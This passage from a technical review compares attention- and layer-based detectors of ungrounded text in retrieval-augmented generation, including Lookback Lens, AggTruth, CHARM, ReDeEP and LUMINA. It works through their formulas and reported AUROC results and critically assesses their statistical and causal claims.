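A tenth of the heads recovers most of the performance, but ten heads are too few, at least when training on question answering. No group of layers is enough by itself either. The best blocks of four were layers 13 to 16 (0.812 and 0.782) and layers 17 to 20 (0.808 and 0.782). The first four layers scored only 0.696 and 0.640.

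A positive weight means that more attention to the passage makes the classifier more likely to label the text as grounded, and a negative weight means the reverse. The classifier needs heads of both kinds, although the hypothesis behind the method suggests that most weights should be positive. Using 100 heads of one sign gives worse results than using 50 of mixed sign, which scored 0.823 and 0.803. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that heads with positive weights fetch information from the passage, while heads with negative weights keep the response consistent with what the model has already written.

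The negative weights may have less interesting explanations. Matys and colleagues found that the heads' values correlate strongly with one another. When two features carry nearly the same information, a regression can use the small difference between them by giving one a positive weight and the other a negative weight. The position effect could also produce negative weights. If many ratios rise together as the response gets longer, subtracting some heads from others cancels the shared rise.

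Matys and colleagues compared heads individually, using total attention to the passage instead of the ratio. For most of their models and datasets, heads attended more to the passage in grounded text, and in some cases almost every head did. So the number of heads that attend less to the passage in grounded text may be smaller than the negative weights suggest, and the sign of a head's weight isn't a reliable way to infer what the head does.

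The weights are also specific to one model. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared the lookback ratios of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on the same ungrounded token from RAGTruth. Both models have 32 layers of 32 heads, so each head in one can be paired with the head at the same position in the other. Across the 1,024 pairs, the correlation was 0.04. Head 13 of layer 30, for example, had a ratio near the maximum in Llama-2-7B and near zero in Mistral-7B. Copying the weights from one model to the other would therefore apply them to the wrong heads. Chuang and colleagues transferred a detector from the 7B to the 13B version of Llama-2, but only after fitting a regression that maps the larger model's heads to the smaller one's.

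### AggTruth

The lookback ratio discards a lot of information, since it ignores which passage tokens a head attends to and how widely it spreads its attention. AggTruth keeps some of this. Matys and colleagues count attention to the passage only, and test four ways of reducing it to one number per head:

- *Sum* is the head's total attention to the passage.
- *Entropy* measures how widely the head spreads its attention.
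- *CosSim* is the average similarity between the head's pattern of attention over the passage and those of the other heads in its layer. The idea is that heads become more alike when the model has no clear focus.
- *JS-Div* measures how far the head's pattern lies from the average pattern in its layer, using the Jensen-Shannon distance between probability distributions.

Entropy and JS-Div need values that sum to one, so the researchers append the attention outside the passage as one extra value. In the earlier example, a head puts 0.6 of its attention on a 400-token passage. Sum is 0.6 wherever in the passage that attention falls. Entropy is 0.97 bits if all of it is on one token and 6.16 bits if it is spread evenly, so Entropy can distinguish a head that copies a date from one that scans the whole text.

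The four measures feed the same kind of classifier as before, a logistic regression on eight-token windows, with GPT-4o again supplying the labels. For Llama-2-7B, the AUROCs on a second dataset of the same task were:

| Detector | Natural Questions to HotPotQA | CNN/Daily Mail to XSum |
|---|---|---|
| AggTruth Sum | 0.723 | 0.706 |
| Lookback Lens, retrained | 0.752 | 0.700 |
| Hidden state, layer 28 | 0.727 | 0.691 |

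Sum is no better than the lookback ratio on the same task. Matys and colleagues recommend Sum mainly because it performed better when they switched between question answering and summarisation.

AggTruth's advantage depends partly on the choice of heads. AggTruth tests several ways of filtering out uninformative heads and reports the one with the best results across the test sets, which favours it over baselines that had no such choice. For the detector trained on question answering, filtering left 48.4% of the heads and gave an AUROC of 0.670 on XSum. With all heads, the AUROC was 0.582, below the retrained Lookback Lens at 0.643. A fair comparison would choose the filter on validation data.

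The best measure also varies between models. JS-Div did best overall for Llama-3.1-8B, scoring 0.845 on HotPotQA and 0.715 on XSum, and for Phi-3.5-mini, scoring 0.712 and 0.703 on the same datasets. For Gemma-2-9B, Matys and colleagues favor Sum, which scored 0.742 and 0.617. All three models date from 2024. Developers would have to repeat the comparison for their own generator.

### Detectors that treat attention as a graph

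Another group of methods treats the text as a graph in which tokens are nodes and attention weights connect them. One of these methods, LLM-Check (2024), summarises the graph with the logarithm of the determinant of a head's attention matrix. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the matrix is triangular and its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries. These entries are the weights that tokens place on themselves, so the score does not measure attention to the passage.

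A spectral method by Binkowski and colleagues (2025) feeds a few eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian to a logistic regression. The Laplacian is a matrix that combines each token's total connection strength with the individual connection weights. It is triangular too, so its eigenvalues also lie on the diagonal, but they reflect connections between tokens as well as each token's attention to itself.

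Frasca and colleagues tested the spectral method and LLM-Check on Mistral-7B, using film questions, pronoun resolution and maths problems. The spectral method had AUROCs between 0.729 and 0.741, below those of the best hidden-state classifiers (0.766 to 0.781). LLM-Check reached at most 0.655. None of these tasks supplies a passage, so the results don't show how well either method would detect ungrounded text in RAG.

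Frasca and colleagues' own detector, CHARM, learns from the graph instead of applying a fixed formula. It draws a connection wherever at least one head gives an earlier token more than 0.05 of its attention, and labels the connection with the weights from all heads. A *graph neural network* then updates each token's vector using the tokens it attends to:

$$h_i' = \text{update}\Big(h_i,\ \underset{j}{\text{mean}}\ \text{message}(h_j, \alpha_{ij}, s_{ij})\Big)$$

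Here $h_i$ is the vector of token $i$, $\alpha_{ij}$ holds the attention weights from $i$ to $j$, and $s_{ij}$ indicates whether $j$ belongs to the prompt or the response. "Message" and "update" are small neural networks trained on the labelled examples. Each token starts with only its attention to itself. If the network repeats the step, a token can also receive information from tokens two connections away.

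This design includes the lookback ratio as a special case. The network can use $s_{ij}$ to add up attention to the prompt and to the response separately, then divide each total by the number of tokens in that part. Frasca and colleagues prove that one round, with summed messages and no 0.05 cut-off, can approximate the ratio to any desired accuracy for texts of limited length.

On Llama-2-7B's responses, split by response and scored token by token, CHARM had an AUROC of 0.748 for question answering and 0.754 for summarisation, compared with 0.719 and 0.744 for a tuned Lookback Lens. CHARM also had a larger area under the precision-recall curve, a measure more sensitive to false alarms when ungrounded tokens are rare. It scored 0.403 against 0.343 for question answering, and 0.227 against 0.197 for summarisation. CHARM's AUROC on summaries fell to 0.708 when the researchers removed the connections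 between tokens and left each token with only its own features, and to 0.705 when they replaced the learned steps with plain averages of attention weights.

Adding hidden states from layer 24 lowered CHARM's AUROC to 0.722 on question answering and 0.709 on summarisation. Frasca and colleagues suspect that attention already carries most of the useful signal on these tasks, and that the extra features led the network to fit accidental patterns. On the maths problems, which have no passage to attend to, adding the hidden states raised the AUROC from 0.765 to 0.808.

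## Weighing copying heads against feed-forward layers

The lookback ratio measures how much a head attends to the passage, but not what information the head passes on or how the rest of the model uses it. ReDeEP, which Sun and colleagues released in October 2024 and published at ICLR in 2025, is meant to cover these later steps. It scores attention heads by how closely the generated text matches the passage tokens they attend to, and feed-forward layers by how much they change the model's prediction. Sun and colleagues argue that models write ungrounded text when copying heads contribute too little and late feed-forward layers contribute too much.

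### Finding copying heads from the weights

A head's query and key weights determine which tokens it attends to. Its value and output weights determine what it adds to the residual stream when it attends to a token. The product of the value and output weights is the head's *output-value matrix*, $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$. To express its effect in tokens, researchers place it between the embedding matrix $W_E$, which turns tokens into vectors, and the unembedding matrix $W_U$:

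$$M = W_E\, W_{OV}\, W_U$$

This matrix has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the amount that full attention to token $i$ would add to the score of token $j$, if no other layer intervened. In a copying head, the diagonal entries tend to be large and positive, so attending to "Berlin" makes "Berlin" more likely.

The usual summary of the matrix is its eigenvalues, the numbers $\lambda$ for which some weighting of tokens $v$ satisfies $vM = \lambda v$. A positive eigenvalue means that attending to a certain mix of tokens raises the scores of the same mix. With a vocabulary of two tokens, a copying head and a suppressing head might have the matrices

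$$M_{\text{copy}} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_{\text{suppress}} = \begin{pmatrix} -3 & 1 \\ 1 & -3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 4 and 2 for the copying head, and −2 and −4 for the suppressing head. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) divides the sum of each head's eigenvalues by the sum of their magnitudes, which gives 1 for the copying head and −1 for the suppressing head. Positive eigenvalues are good evidence of copying but don't guarantee it for every token. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, 3) and (−2, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but attending to the first token lowers that token's own score.

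Llama-2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and Sun and colleagues consider the eigenvalues of such large matrices too computationally demanding to calculate. They instead estimate them using the trace and Gershgorin's theorem. The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues. Under Gershgorin's theorem, every eigenvalue lies in at least one disc centred on a diagonal entry, with a radius equal to the sum of the magnitudes of the other entries in that row. They count the outliers among the edges of these discs, then rank the heads by how few outliers they have and by the absolute value of the trace. The sum of the two ranks is the copying score.

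Taking the absolute value discards the sign. In the example, the traces are 6 and −6 and every disc has radius 1, so the two heads would get the same copying score even though they have opposite effects. Some of the "copying heads" in ReDeEP may therefore suppress the tokens they attend to.

The shortcut also seems unnecessary. Each head in Llama-2-7B passes its information through a vector of 128 numbers, so $M$ has at most 128 non-zero eigenvalues. These are also the non-zero eigenvalues of the 128 × 128 matrix $W_O W_U W_E W_V$, so a developer can compute them exactly for all 1,024 heads and keep the sign.

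A head's weights show what it would do if it attended to a token, not how often it does so in practice. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute most retrieval from long texts to one special type of head. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* objects that existing methods for finding such heads test them on literal copying, whereas a real question may share no words with the relevant passage. The eigenvalue method has a similar bias because it looks for tokens that raise their own scores. A head that helps the model paraphrase the passage could rank low.

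### The external context score

For each generated token and each head, ReDeEP takes the 10% of passage tokens with the highest attention weights. In a 400-token passage, that is 40 tokens. It averages their hidden states at the last layer, $L$, and computes the cosine similarity between this average and the current token's last-layer hidden state:

$$E_n^{l,h} = \cos(e,\, x_n^L), \qquad e = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{j \in I} x_j^L$$

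Here $I$ is the set of selected passage tokens for head $h$ in layer $l$. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, if the selected tokens have hidden states (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), their average is (0.8, 0.4). A current token with hidden state (1, 0) then scores 0.89, while one with (0, 1) scores 0.45. The score of a response is the mean of its token scores.

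The attention weights only determine which tokens enter the average. A head that puts 0.6 of its attention on the passage gets the same score as one that puts 0.001 there if both contribute the same 40 tokens. The external context score therefore leaves out what the lookback ratio measures. It also avoids some of that ratio's problems, since the cosine doesn't change just because the response gets longer.

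Text can score high even when the passage doesn't support it. The ultrasound answer described earlier takes the range "20 and 32 weeks" from the passage and attaches it to the wrong claim. If a head attends to the passage's sentence about 3D scans, that sentence would probably match the answer closely, so the score could be high where the error occurs.

### The parametric knowledge score

To score a feed-forward layer, ReDeEP applies the logit lens to the residual stream just before and just after the layer. This gives two probability distributions over the next token, $p$ and $q$. The score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them, which compares each distribution with their average $m$:

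$$P_n^l = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

where $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m) = \sum_i p_i \ln (p_i/m_i)$. Suppose the only possible tokens are "Berlin" and "Paris", and that a layer changes their probabilities from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.2, 0.8). The average is (0.4, 0.6), and

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m) = 0.6\ln\tfrac{0.6}{0.4} + 0.4\ln\tfrac{0.4}{0.6} = 0.081$$

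$$\text{KL}(q\,\|\,m) = 0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.4} + 0.8\ln\tfrac{0.8}{0.6} = 0.092$$

The score is the mean of the two, about 0.086 nats. (A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms.) The score can range from 0, when the layer changes nothing, to $\ln 2$, about 0.693.

The divergence is symmetric, so a layer that changes the probabilities from (0.2, 0.8) back to (0.6, 0.4) also scores 0.086. If the passage gives "Berlin", one of these layers pushes the model towards an error and the other corrects it.

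### Combining the scores

ReDeEP adds up the feed-forward scores over a set of layers $F$, and subtracts the context scores over a set of copying heads $A$:

$$H(t) = \alpha \sum_{l \in F} P_t^l \;-\; \beta \sum_{(l,h) \in A} E_t^{l,h}$$

A token with a higher $H$ is more likely to be ungrounded, and a response's score is the mean $H$ of its tokens. Sun and colleagues describe this as a regression, but it has only two weights, which all the selected layers and heads share. They fix $\alpha$ at 1 and tune only $\beta$ and the numbers of heads and layers.

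The chunk-level version uses longer pieces of text. A standard tool splits the passage and the response into chunks. For each head and each response chunk, the method finds the passage chunk with the highest average attention. A separate embedding model, BGE, turns both chunks into vectors, and their cosine similarity replaces the external context score. The parametric knowledge score is the average over the tokens in a chunk. For the similarity score, the generator's attention only determines which passage chunk is compared. BGE computes the score from the two texts, so this half of the method is partly an outside text checker.

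The researchers chose the settings on a validation set for RAGTruth and by two-fold validation for Dolly (AC). The selected settings were:

| Dataset | Generator | Token version | Chunk version |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Llama-2-7B | 1 head, 10 layers, β = 0.2 | 3 heads, 4 layers, β = 0.6 |
| RAGTruth | Llama-2-13B | 2 heads, 17 layers, β = 0.6 | 9 heads, 3 layers, β = 1.8 |
| RAGTruth | Llama-3-8B | 3 heads, 30 layers, β = 0.4 | 2 heads, 5 layers, β = 1.2 |
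| Dolly (AC) | Llama-2-7B | 4 heads, 3 layers, β = 0.2 | 7 heads, 3 layers, β = 1.6 |
| Dolly (AC) | Llama-2-13B | 4 heads, 5 layers, β = 0.6 | 11 heads, 3 layers, β = 0.2 |
| Dolly (AC) | Llama-3-8B | 1 head, 1 layer, β = 0.1 | 1 head, 1 layer, β = 0.1 |

The settings vary a lot, and Yeh and colleagues criticise ReDeEP for needing them tuned for each model and dataset. The setting for Llama-3-8B uses 30 of the model's 32 layers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that late layers cause ungrounded output. The weights are hard to interpret unless the two scores are on comparable scales. The raw feed-forward scores are so small that Sun and colleagues multiply them by 100,000 for one of their plots, so a developer who reimplements the method should rescale them before applying the weights.

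*InterpDetect* (2025) computes the context score for every head and the knowledge score for every layer instead of choosing heads and layers by hand. A trained classifier then uses all the scores to predict a label for each span.

### How the scores differ on ungrounded text

Sun and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B on RAGTruth's training set and compared each head's mean context score on grounded and ungrounded responses. The mean was higher on grounded responses for 1,006 of the 1,024 heads. *InterpDetect* also finds lower context scores on ungrounded responses.

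The 1,006 heads don't provide independent evidence, because every head's score uses the same last-layer hidden states and the heads differ only in which passage tokens they select. If grounded responses resemble the passage more than ungrounded ones do, almost any selection of tokens will show a difference between them. Picking 10% of the passage tokens at random would be a useful control. If the difference were just as large, the score would reflect general similarity to the passage rather than anything about the heads.

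The comparison also pools RAGTruth's three tasks. Business overviews, the task with the most ungrounded responses, start from structured records instead of prose. If generated prose resembles a structured record less than it resembles a news article, the context score will be lower on the task with the most errors, even if it can't separate grounded from ungrounded responses within a task. Comparing the two groups within each task would show whether it can.

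Copying heads show a larger difference between grounded and ungrounded responses than other heads do. Across heads, the copying score correlates at 0.41 with the size of this difference and at 0.46 with how well the head's context score tracks the labels. These correlations are moderate, accounting for about 17% and 21% of the variation between heads. They might be higher if the copying score distinguished copying from suppression.

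The knowledge score of feed-forward layers is higher on ungrounded responses, most clearly in the later layers, where it also correlates with the labels. Sun and colleagues call these layers "Knowledge FFNs".

### Detection results

ReDeEP's AUROCs on the two datasets are below, alongside the best scores from the competing methods that Sun and colleagues tested. The two Llama-2 models date from 2023 and Llama-3-8B from 2024.

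| Dataset | Generator | Token version | Chunk version | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Llama-2-7B | 0.733 | 0.746 | 0.729 (RAGAS) |
| RAGTruth | Llama-2-13B | 0.818 | 0.824 | 0.809 (SEP) |
| RAGTruth | Llama-3-8B | 0.752 | 0.729 | 0.709 (SAPLMA) |
| Dolly (AC) | Llama-2-7B | 0.688 | 0.795 | 0.711 (TruLens) |
| Dolly (AC) | Llama-2-13B | 0.723 | 0.842 | 0.721 (EigenScore) |
| Dolly (AC) | Llama-3-8B | 0.670 | 0.735 | 0.704 (TruLens) |

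RAGAS and TruLens use GPT-4o-mini to compare the response with the passage. SEP and SAPLMA train classifiers on hidden states, and EigenScore measures how much several responses to the same prompt differ in meaning. The comparison does not include Lookback Lens.

The better version of ReDeEP scores highest in every row, but on RAGTruth its lead is only about 0.02 for the Llama-2 models and 0.04 for Llama-3-8B. With 450 test responses, about half of them ungrounded, an AUROC near 0.75 has a 95% interval of roughly ±0.045. The interval for a difference between two detectors on the same responses is usually narrower, but leads this small could still be due to chance. On Dolly (AC), the leads for the Llama-2 models are larger, at 0.08 and 0.12, but that dataset has only about 100 responses per model, which roughly doubles the interval.

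The published table also seems to contain a copying error. Four competing methods (SelfCheckGPT, perplexity, length-normalised entropy and an energy score) have identical results to four decimals for Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B on both datasets, which would almost never happen with two models that wrote different responses. ReDeEP's own RAGTruth results look sound, since Yeh and colleagues reran the method on the same three models and got AUROCs of 0.727, 0.806 and 0.750.

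Sun and colleagues also tested each score alone. The AUROCs on RAGTruth were:

| Generator | Version | Knowledge score only | Context score only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Token | 0.695 | 0.723 | 0.733 |
| Llama-2-13B | Token | 0.721 | 0.804 | 0.818 |
| Llama-3-8B | Token | 0.610 | 0.734 | 0.752 |
| Llama-2-7B | Chunk | 0.618 | 0.710 | 0.746 |
| Llama-2-13B | Chunk | 0.661 | 0.723 | 0.824 |
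| Llama-3-8B | Chunk | 0.608 | 0.692 | 0.729 |

At the token level, the context score contributes most of the detection performance, and the knowledge score adds only 0.01 to 0.02. For Llama-2-7B, a single head reaches 0.723. The knowledge score adds more at the chunk level, especially for Llama-2-13B. On Dolly (AC), the relative contributions of the two scores vary. For Llama-3-8B at the chunk level, the knowledge score alone reaches 0.733, and adding the context score raises this by only 0.002.

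These gains show that each score contains information the other lacks. Sun and colleagues read them as evidence that ReDeEP separates two causes that other detectors mix together. But two imperfect predictors often do better together, whatever they measure, so the gains don't show that the scores isolate the separate effects of the passage and stored knowledge.

### What the interventions establish

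The comparisons so far are correlations, so Sun and colleagues also changed the model's computation. For the 32 heads with the highest copying scores, they replaced the attention scores with random numbers from a standard normal distribution. As a control, they did the same to the nearest other heads in the same layers. In a separate test, they multiplied the output of five Knowledge FFNs by ten and compared the effect with that of amplifying neighbouring layers.

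Sun and colleagues measured the change in *negative log-likelihood* on grounded responses. This loss rises when the model assigns a lower probability to the text. For example, if the probability of a token falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the loss on that token rises by 0.69. Disturbing the copying heads or the Knowledge FFNs changed the loss much more than disturbing the controls did. They conclude that both components have a causal relationship with ungrounded output.

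The experiment supports the narrower claim that these components matter for predicting grounded text. A rise in loss means the model assigns less probability to the original response, but that probability could have shifted to a refusal, gibberish or a different wording that the passage also supports. Testing the stronger claim would require generating new responses with the components disturbed and counting how many are ungrounded. The researchers' reweighting method, AARF, applies the finding more directly by boosting copying heads and damping feed-forward layers during generation, but it changes both at once.

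The interventions are also severe. After softmax, random scores over 1,000 tokens spread attention so thinly that even the highest-scoring token typically gets under 2%. This removes a head's attention to the passage, but also to the question, the response so far and any attention sink, any of which the model might need to predict the text. Multiplying a layer's output by ten gives later layers inputs unlike those in training. A more specific test would remove attention to the passage alone, or amplify a layer by a factor closer to its natural variation.

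### Information lost after attention

An external context score can be low because a head attended to the wrong part of the passage, or because the model attended to the right part and then failed to use it. Sun and colleagues tested which is more common. They took ungrounded responses by Llama-2-7B from RAGTruth and split each passage into spans. For each ungrounded part of a response, they found the passage span that received the most attention and used GPT-4o to label whether that span could support the existence of a conflict with the response. The label was yes in 77.5% of cases, and they conclude that the model usually loses the information after its heads have attended to it.

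If so, a detector that uses only attention weights will miss many errors, because the attention looks mostly normal. This might be one reason the lookback ratio reaches only about 0.7 to 0.75 on new text. The noise experiment is also limited in what it can explain, because random attention imitates a head that attends to the wrong place, which by this count accounts for only 22.5% of cases.

The 77.5% figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. If a passage contains only a few long spans, the most-attended one may often include the relevant sentence by chance. GPT-4o also received the annotators' reason for the label, which could make it more likely to report a conflict. The question also suits contradictions better than additions, which are more common in RAGTruth. If a response includes a made-up happy hour for a bar, the passage has no relevant span to find. Repeating the check on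 randomly chosen spans would show how much of the 77.5% to attribute to attention.

Sun and colleagues suggest that other heads might suppress what the copying heads retrieve. This makes the missing sign in their copying score more important, because the score doesn't distinguish the heads suspected of suppression from the copying heads.

### Does a shift in prediction come from stored knowledge?

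ReDeEP treats any change that a feed-forward layer makes to the prediction as parametric knowledge. But the layer's input also carries information from the passage, and the layer can change the prediction by helping the model interpret that information, for example by turning a date into a duration. The knowledge score counts this change the same way as a fact recalled from training.

The layer may also add no new content. If it changes the probabilities of "Berlin" and "Paris" from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.9, 0.1), it only strengthens the answer that was already more likely, yet the score is 0.063, not far below the 0.086 for making the other answer more likely. Conversely, a layer can retrieve a stored fact that only later layers turn into a prediction, so the logit lens may show little change at the layer that retrieved it.

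Sun and colleagues compared cases where Llama-2-7B did and did not appear to have the answer in memory. They took prompts with grounded responses and had the model answer them again without the documents. They used GPT-4o to judge which new answers matched the originals, and the matching cases formed the "known" set. The knowledge score was lower and the context score higher on this set than on ungrounded responses. Sun and colleagues infer that the model relies less on its memory when the answer is stored there, and that relying on memory too much causes errors.

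This result weakens the idea that the score measures stored knowledge, since the score is lower where the model demonstrably has some. The score may instead measure how much the prediction is still changing in the late layers. If the model knows the answer and the passage confirms it, the early layers may already favor that answer, leaving little for later layers to change. A hard question would leave more to change and would also be more likely to produce an error. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because every response in the known set is grounded and every response in the comparison set is ungrounded. Comparing known and unknown answers among grounded responses would separate the effect of knowledge from that of correctness.

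Yeh and colleagues raise the broader objection that ReDeEP links its scores to hallucination without checking that the scores measure the model's use of the passage or of its memory. The edited-passage test by Abbas and colleagues, described earlier, is one way to check this. If the knowledge score measures use of memory, it should be higher when the model repeats the original date from memory than when it gives the false date from the passage.

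## Later measures of reliance on the passage

Yeh and colleagues designed LUMINA, released in 2025 and revised in 2026, partly to answer this objection. Like ReDeEP, it subtracts a score for use of the passage from a score for use of stored knowledge. It doesn't rely on particular heads or layers, so developers have much less to tune. The researchers also tested whether the scores behave as valid measures of use should.

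### Swapping the documents

LUMINA runs the finished response through the model twice, first with the retrieved documents in the prompt and then with documents from an unrelated example. The question and response stay the same. At each token this gives two distributions for the next token, $P$ with the retrieved documents and $Q$ with the unrelated ones. If the model relies on the retrieved documents, swapping them should change its prediction.

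LUMINA measures the change with *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which takes into account how similar the tokens are. The similarity $k(u,v)$ of two tokens is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \cos(E_u, E_v))$, where $E_u$ and $E_v$ are their embeddings. The context score is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \sum_{u,v} P_u P_v\, k(u,v) + \sum_{u,v} Q_u Q_v\, k(u,v) - 2\sum_{u,v} P_u Q_v\, k(u,v)$$

With this similarity, the formula reduces to $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mu_P - \mu_Q \rVert^2$, where $\mu_P$ and $\mu_Q$ are the average token embeddings under $P$ and $Q$, with each embedding first scaled to length one.

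Suppose the embeddings are (1, 0) for "Berlin", (0.8, 0.6) for "Paris" and (0, 1) for "unclear". With the right documents, the model gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.9 and "Paris" 0.1. With the wrong ones, it gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The averages are (0.98, 0.06) and (0.86, 0.42), so the score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.12^2 + 0.36^2) = 0.072$$

If the wrong documents had moved the same 0.6 of probability from "Berlin" to "unclear", the score would be 0.36, five times as high. The measure therefore gives little weight to a switch between similar tokens. If numbers have similar embeddings, a passage that changes the model's answer from "17" to "20" will barely raise the score, although a wrong number can be a serious error.

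The score also doesn't depend on which token the response contains. If the documents make "Berlin" more likely but the model picks "Paris", "Paris" still gets a high context score. The drop in log-probability that Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure avoids this problem. Both methods work poorly when the model can already answer without the documents.

### Measuring when the layers settle

The knowledge score measures how late the model settles on its prediction. LUMINA finds the most probable next token and uses the logit lens to read that token's probability at every layer. If the final probability of "Berlin" is 0.8 and a layer gives it 0.2, the layer's shortfall $s_l$ is 75%. Readings above the final probability count as no shortfall. The score combines the shortfalls with the entropy $H_l$ of each layer's distribution, giving later layers more weight:

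$$R = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} l\, s_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} l / H_l}$$

Suppose the first three layers of a four-layer model give "Berlin" probabilities of 0, 0.2 and 0.8. The numerator is then 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.75 + 3 × 0 = 2.5. With probabilities of 0, 0 and 0.4, the numerator is 4.5. If the entropy is 2 nats at every layer, the denominator is 3, so the scores are 0.83 and 1.5.

Yeh and colleagues interpret late settling as a sign that the layers are adding stored knowledge, but, as with ReDeEP's knowledge score, it could also mean that the question is hard. $R$ also rises with the layers' uncertainty. When all layers have the same entropy, $R$ equals that entropy times the weighted average shortfall.

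An ablation suggests that uncertainty does much of the work. The AUROCs on RAGTruth with each part of the formula were:

| Model | Layer-weighted shortfall only | Entropy part only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.702 | 0.716 | 0.765 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.801 | 0.843 | 0.855 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.751 | 0.768 | 0.770 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.611 | 0.672 | 0.768 |

LUMINA then multiplies $R$ by the ratio of the response token's probability to that of the most probable token, so a token with a tenth of the top probability keeps only a tenth of its knowledge score. This seems risky, because picking an unlikely token is one way errors can enter a response.

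The final score for a token is half the knowledge score minus half the context score, and a response's score is the average over its tokens. Equal weights don't give the two scores equal influence, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, $R$ can in principle reach about 10, while the context score can't exceed 2. Equal weighting, the default, was still the best of nine settings for Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B did best with a weight of 0.2 on the knowledge score, but using the default instead lowered the area under the precision-recall curve by less than 0.025.

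### Testing what the scores measure

Yeh and colleagues derived four predictions that should hold if the scores measure use of the passage and of stored knowledge. They tested them on RAGTruth with the same four models:

| Prediction | t-statistics |
|---|---|
| Context score is higher for answers written with documents than without | 73 to 94 |
| Context score is higher for summaries than for question answering | 6 to 28 |
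| Knowledge score is higher without documents than with them | 91 to 109 |
| Knowledge score is higher for business overviews than for summaries | 8 to 16 |

All the results are statistically significant, but each test uses more than 65,000 tokens, so even tiny differences would be significant. If 65,000 tokens are split evenly into two groups, a t-statistic of 6 corresponds to a difference of only about 0.05 standard deviations. The tests also seem to treat tokens as independent, which overstates the evidence because tokens in the same response are related.

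These tests can reveal a bad measure, but passing them doesn't show that a measure is good. The first prediction is almost true by construction, since random documents can't displace relevant information from a prompt that has none. A measure of question difficulty would probably pass the third test, because questions are usually harder without documents. The second and fourth tests compare tasks that also differ in format and wording. Within a single response, a detector has to tell which tokens came from the passage and which came from the model's memory, but none of the four tests checks this. Yeh and colleagues don't report whether ReDeEP's scores would pass.

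### Detection results

The table compares LUMINA with ReDeEP, which Yeh and colleagues reran, and with length-normalised entropy. This last method is a simple baseline that averages the model's uncertainty about the next token over the response. The Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B date from 2023, and Llama-3-8B from 2024.

| Dataset | Generator | Length-normalised entropy | ReDeEP | LUMINA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
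| RAGTruth | Llama-2-7B | 0.696 | 0.727 | 0.765 |
| RAGTruth | Llama-2-13B | 0.768 | 0.806 | 0.857 |
| RAGTruth | Llama-3-8B | 0.707 | 0.750 | 0.745 |
| RAGTruth | Mistral-7B | 0.761 | 0.762 | 0.769 |
| HalluRAG | Llama-2-7B | 0.910 | 0.677 | 0.915 |
| HalluRAG | Llama-2-13B | 0.783 | 0.765 | 0.917 |
| HalluRAG | Mistral-7B | 0.919 | 0.787 | 0.990 |

On RAGTruth, LUMINA clearly improves on the entropy baseline for the two Llama-2 models. For Mistral-7B, the three methods are nearly level, and Focus, another uncertainty method, scores higher than all three, at 0.780. ReDeEP is slightly ahead for Llama-3-8B, but the ablation gives 0.770 for the full LUMINA score on that model, compared with 0.745 here. This unexplained difference is large enough to change which method scores highest.

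The HalluRAG results, which look more impressive, come from very small test sets. Yeh and colleagues use only answerable questions and, judging by their precision and recall figures, have roughly 80 responses per generator. About 20 are ungrounded for Llama-2-7B, 12 for Llama-2-13B and 10 for Mistral-7B. For the Llama-2 models, that gives a 95% interval of around ±0.1. The difference between 0.910 and 0.915 for Llama-2-7B is therefore negligible, and a developer could get about the same result from the output probabilities alone.

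Entropy could do well simply because ungrounded answers tend to differ in length from grounded ones. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) controls for this by matching answers on length until length alone predicts the label no better than chance. It then applies its combined uncertainty score to 875 RAGTruth question-answering responses, using four models that didn't write them. The score does worse than in the controlled benchmark but stays above chance for every model.

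LUMINA needs no labelled examples, yet it scored higher on RAGTruth than SAPLMA, a classifier trained on hidden states, for Llama-2-7B (0.765 against 0.651) and Llama-2-13B (0.857 against 0.834). SAPLMA scored higher for Mistral-7B, at 0.807.

LUMINA can miss short ungrounded passages because it averages over the whole response. Yeh and colleagues asked GPT-5 to sort 50 ungrounded responses that LUMINA had missed, and it put 64% of them in a category for low-scoring summaries whose text was mostly grounded. In a 100-token summary with five ungrounded tokens, the other 95 dominate the average. Scoring each sentence separately might help.

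### Incomplete documents and other models' text

Yeh and colleagues tested LUMINA with imperfect documents by removing up to 30% of the sentences from the retrieved documents and adding up to 30% of them to the random ones. For Llama-2-13B, the area under the precision-recall curve fell by more than 0.1. It stayed fairly stable for the other models, and removing sentences improved the result for Llama-3-8B. Results varied little with the choice of random document, with a standard deviation below 0.0025 across five choices.

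The generators had written these responses from the complete documents, and the labels refer to those documents too. The test therefore shows how LUMINA works when only the detector receives an incomplete copy, but not when poor retrieval leaves the generator with incomplete documents.

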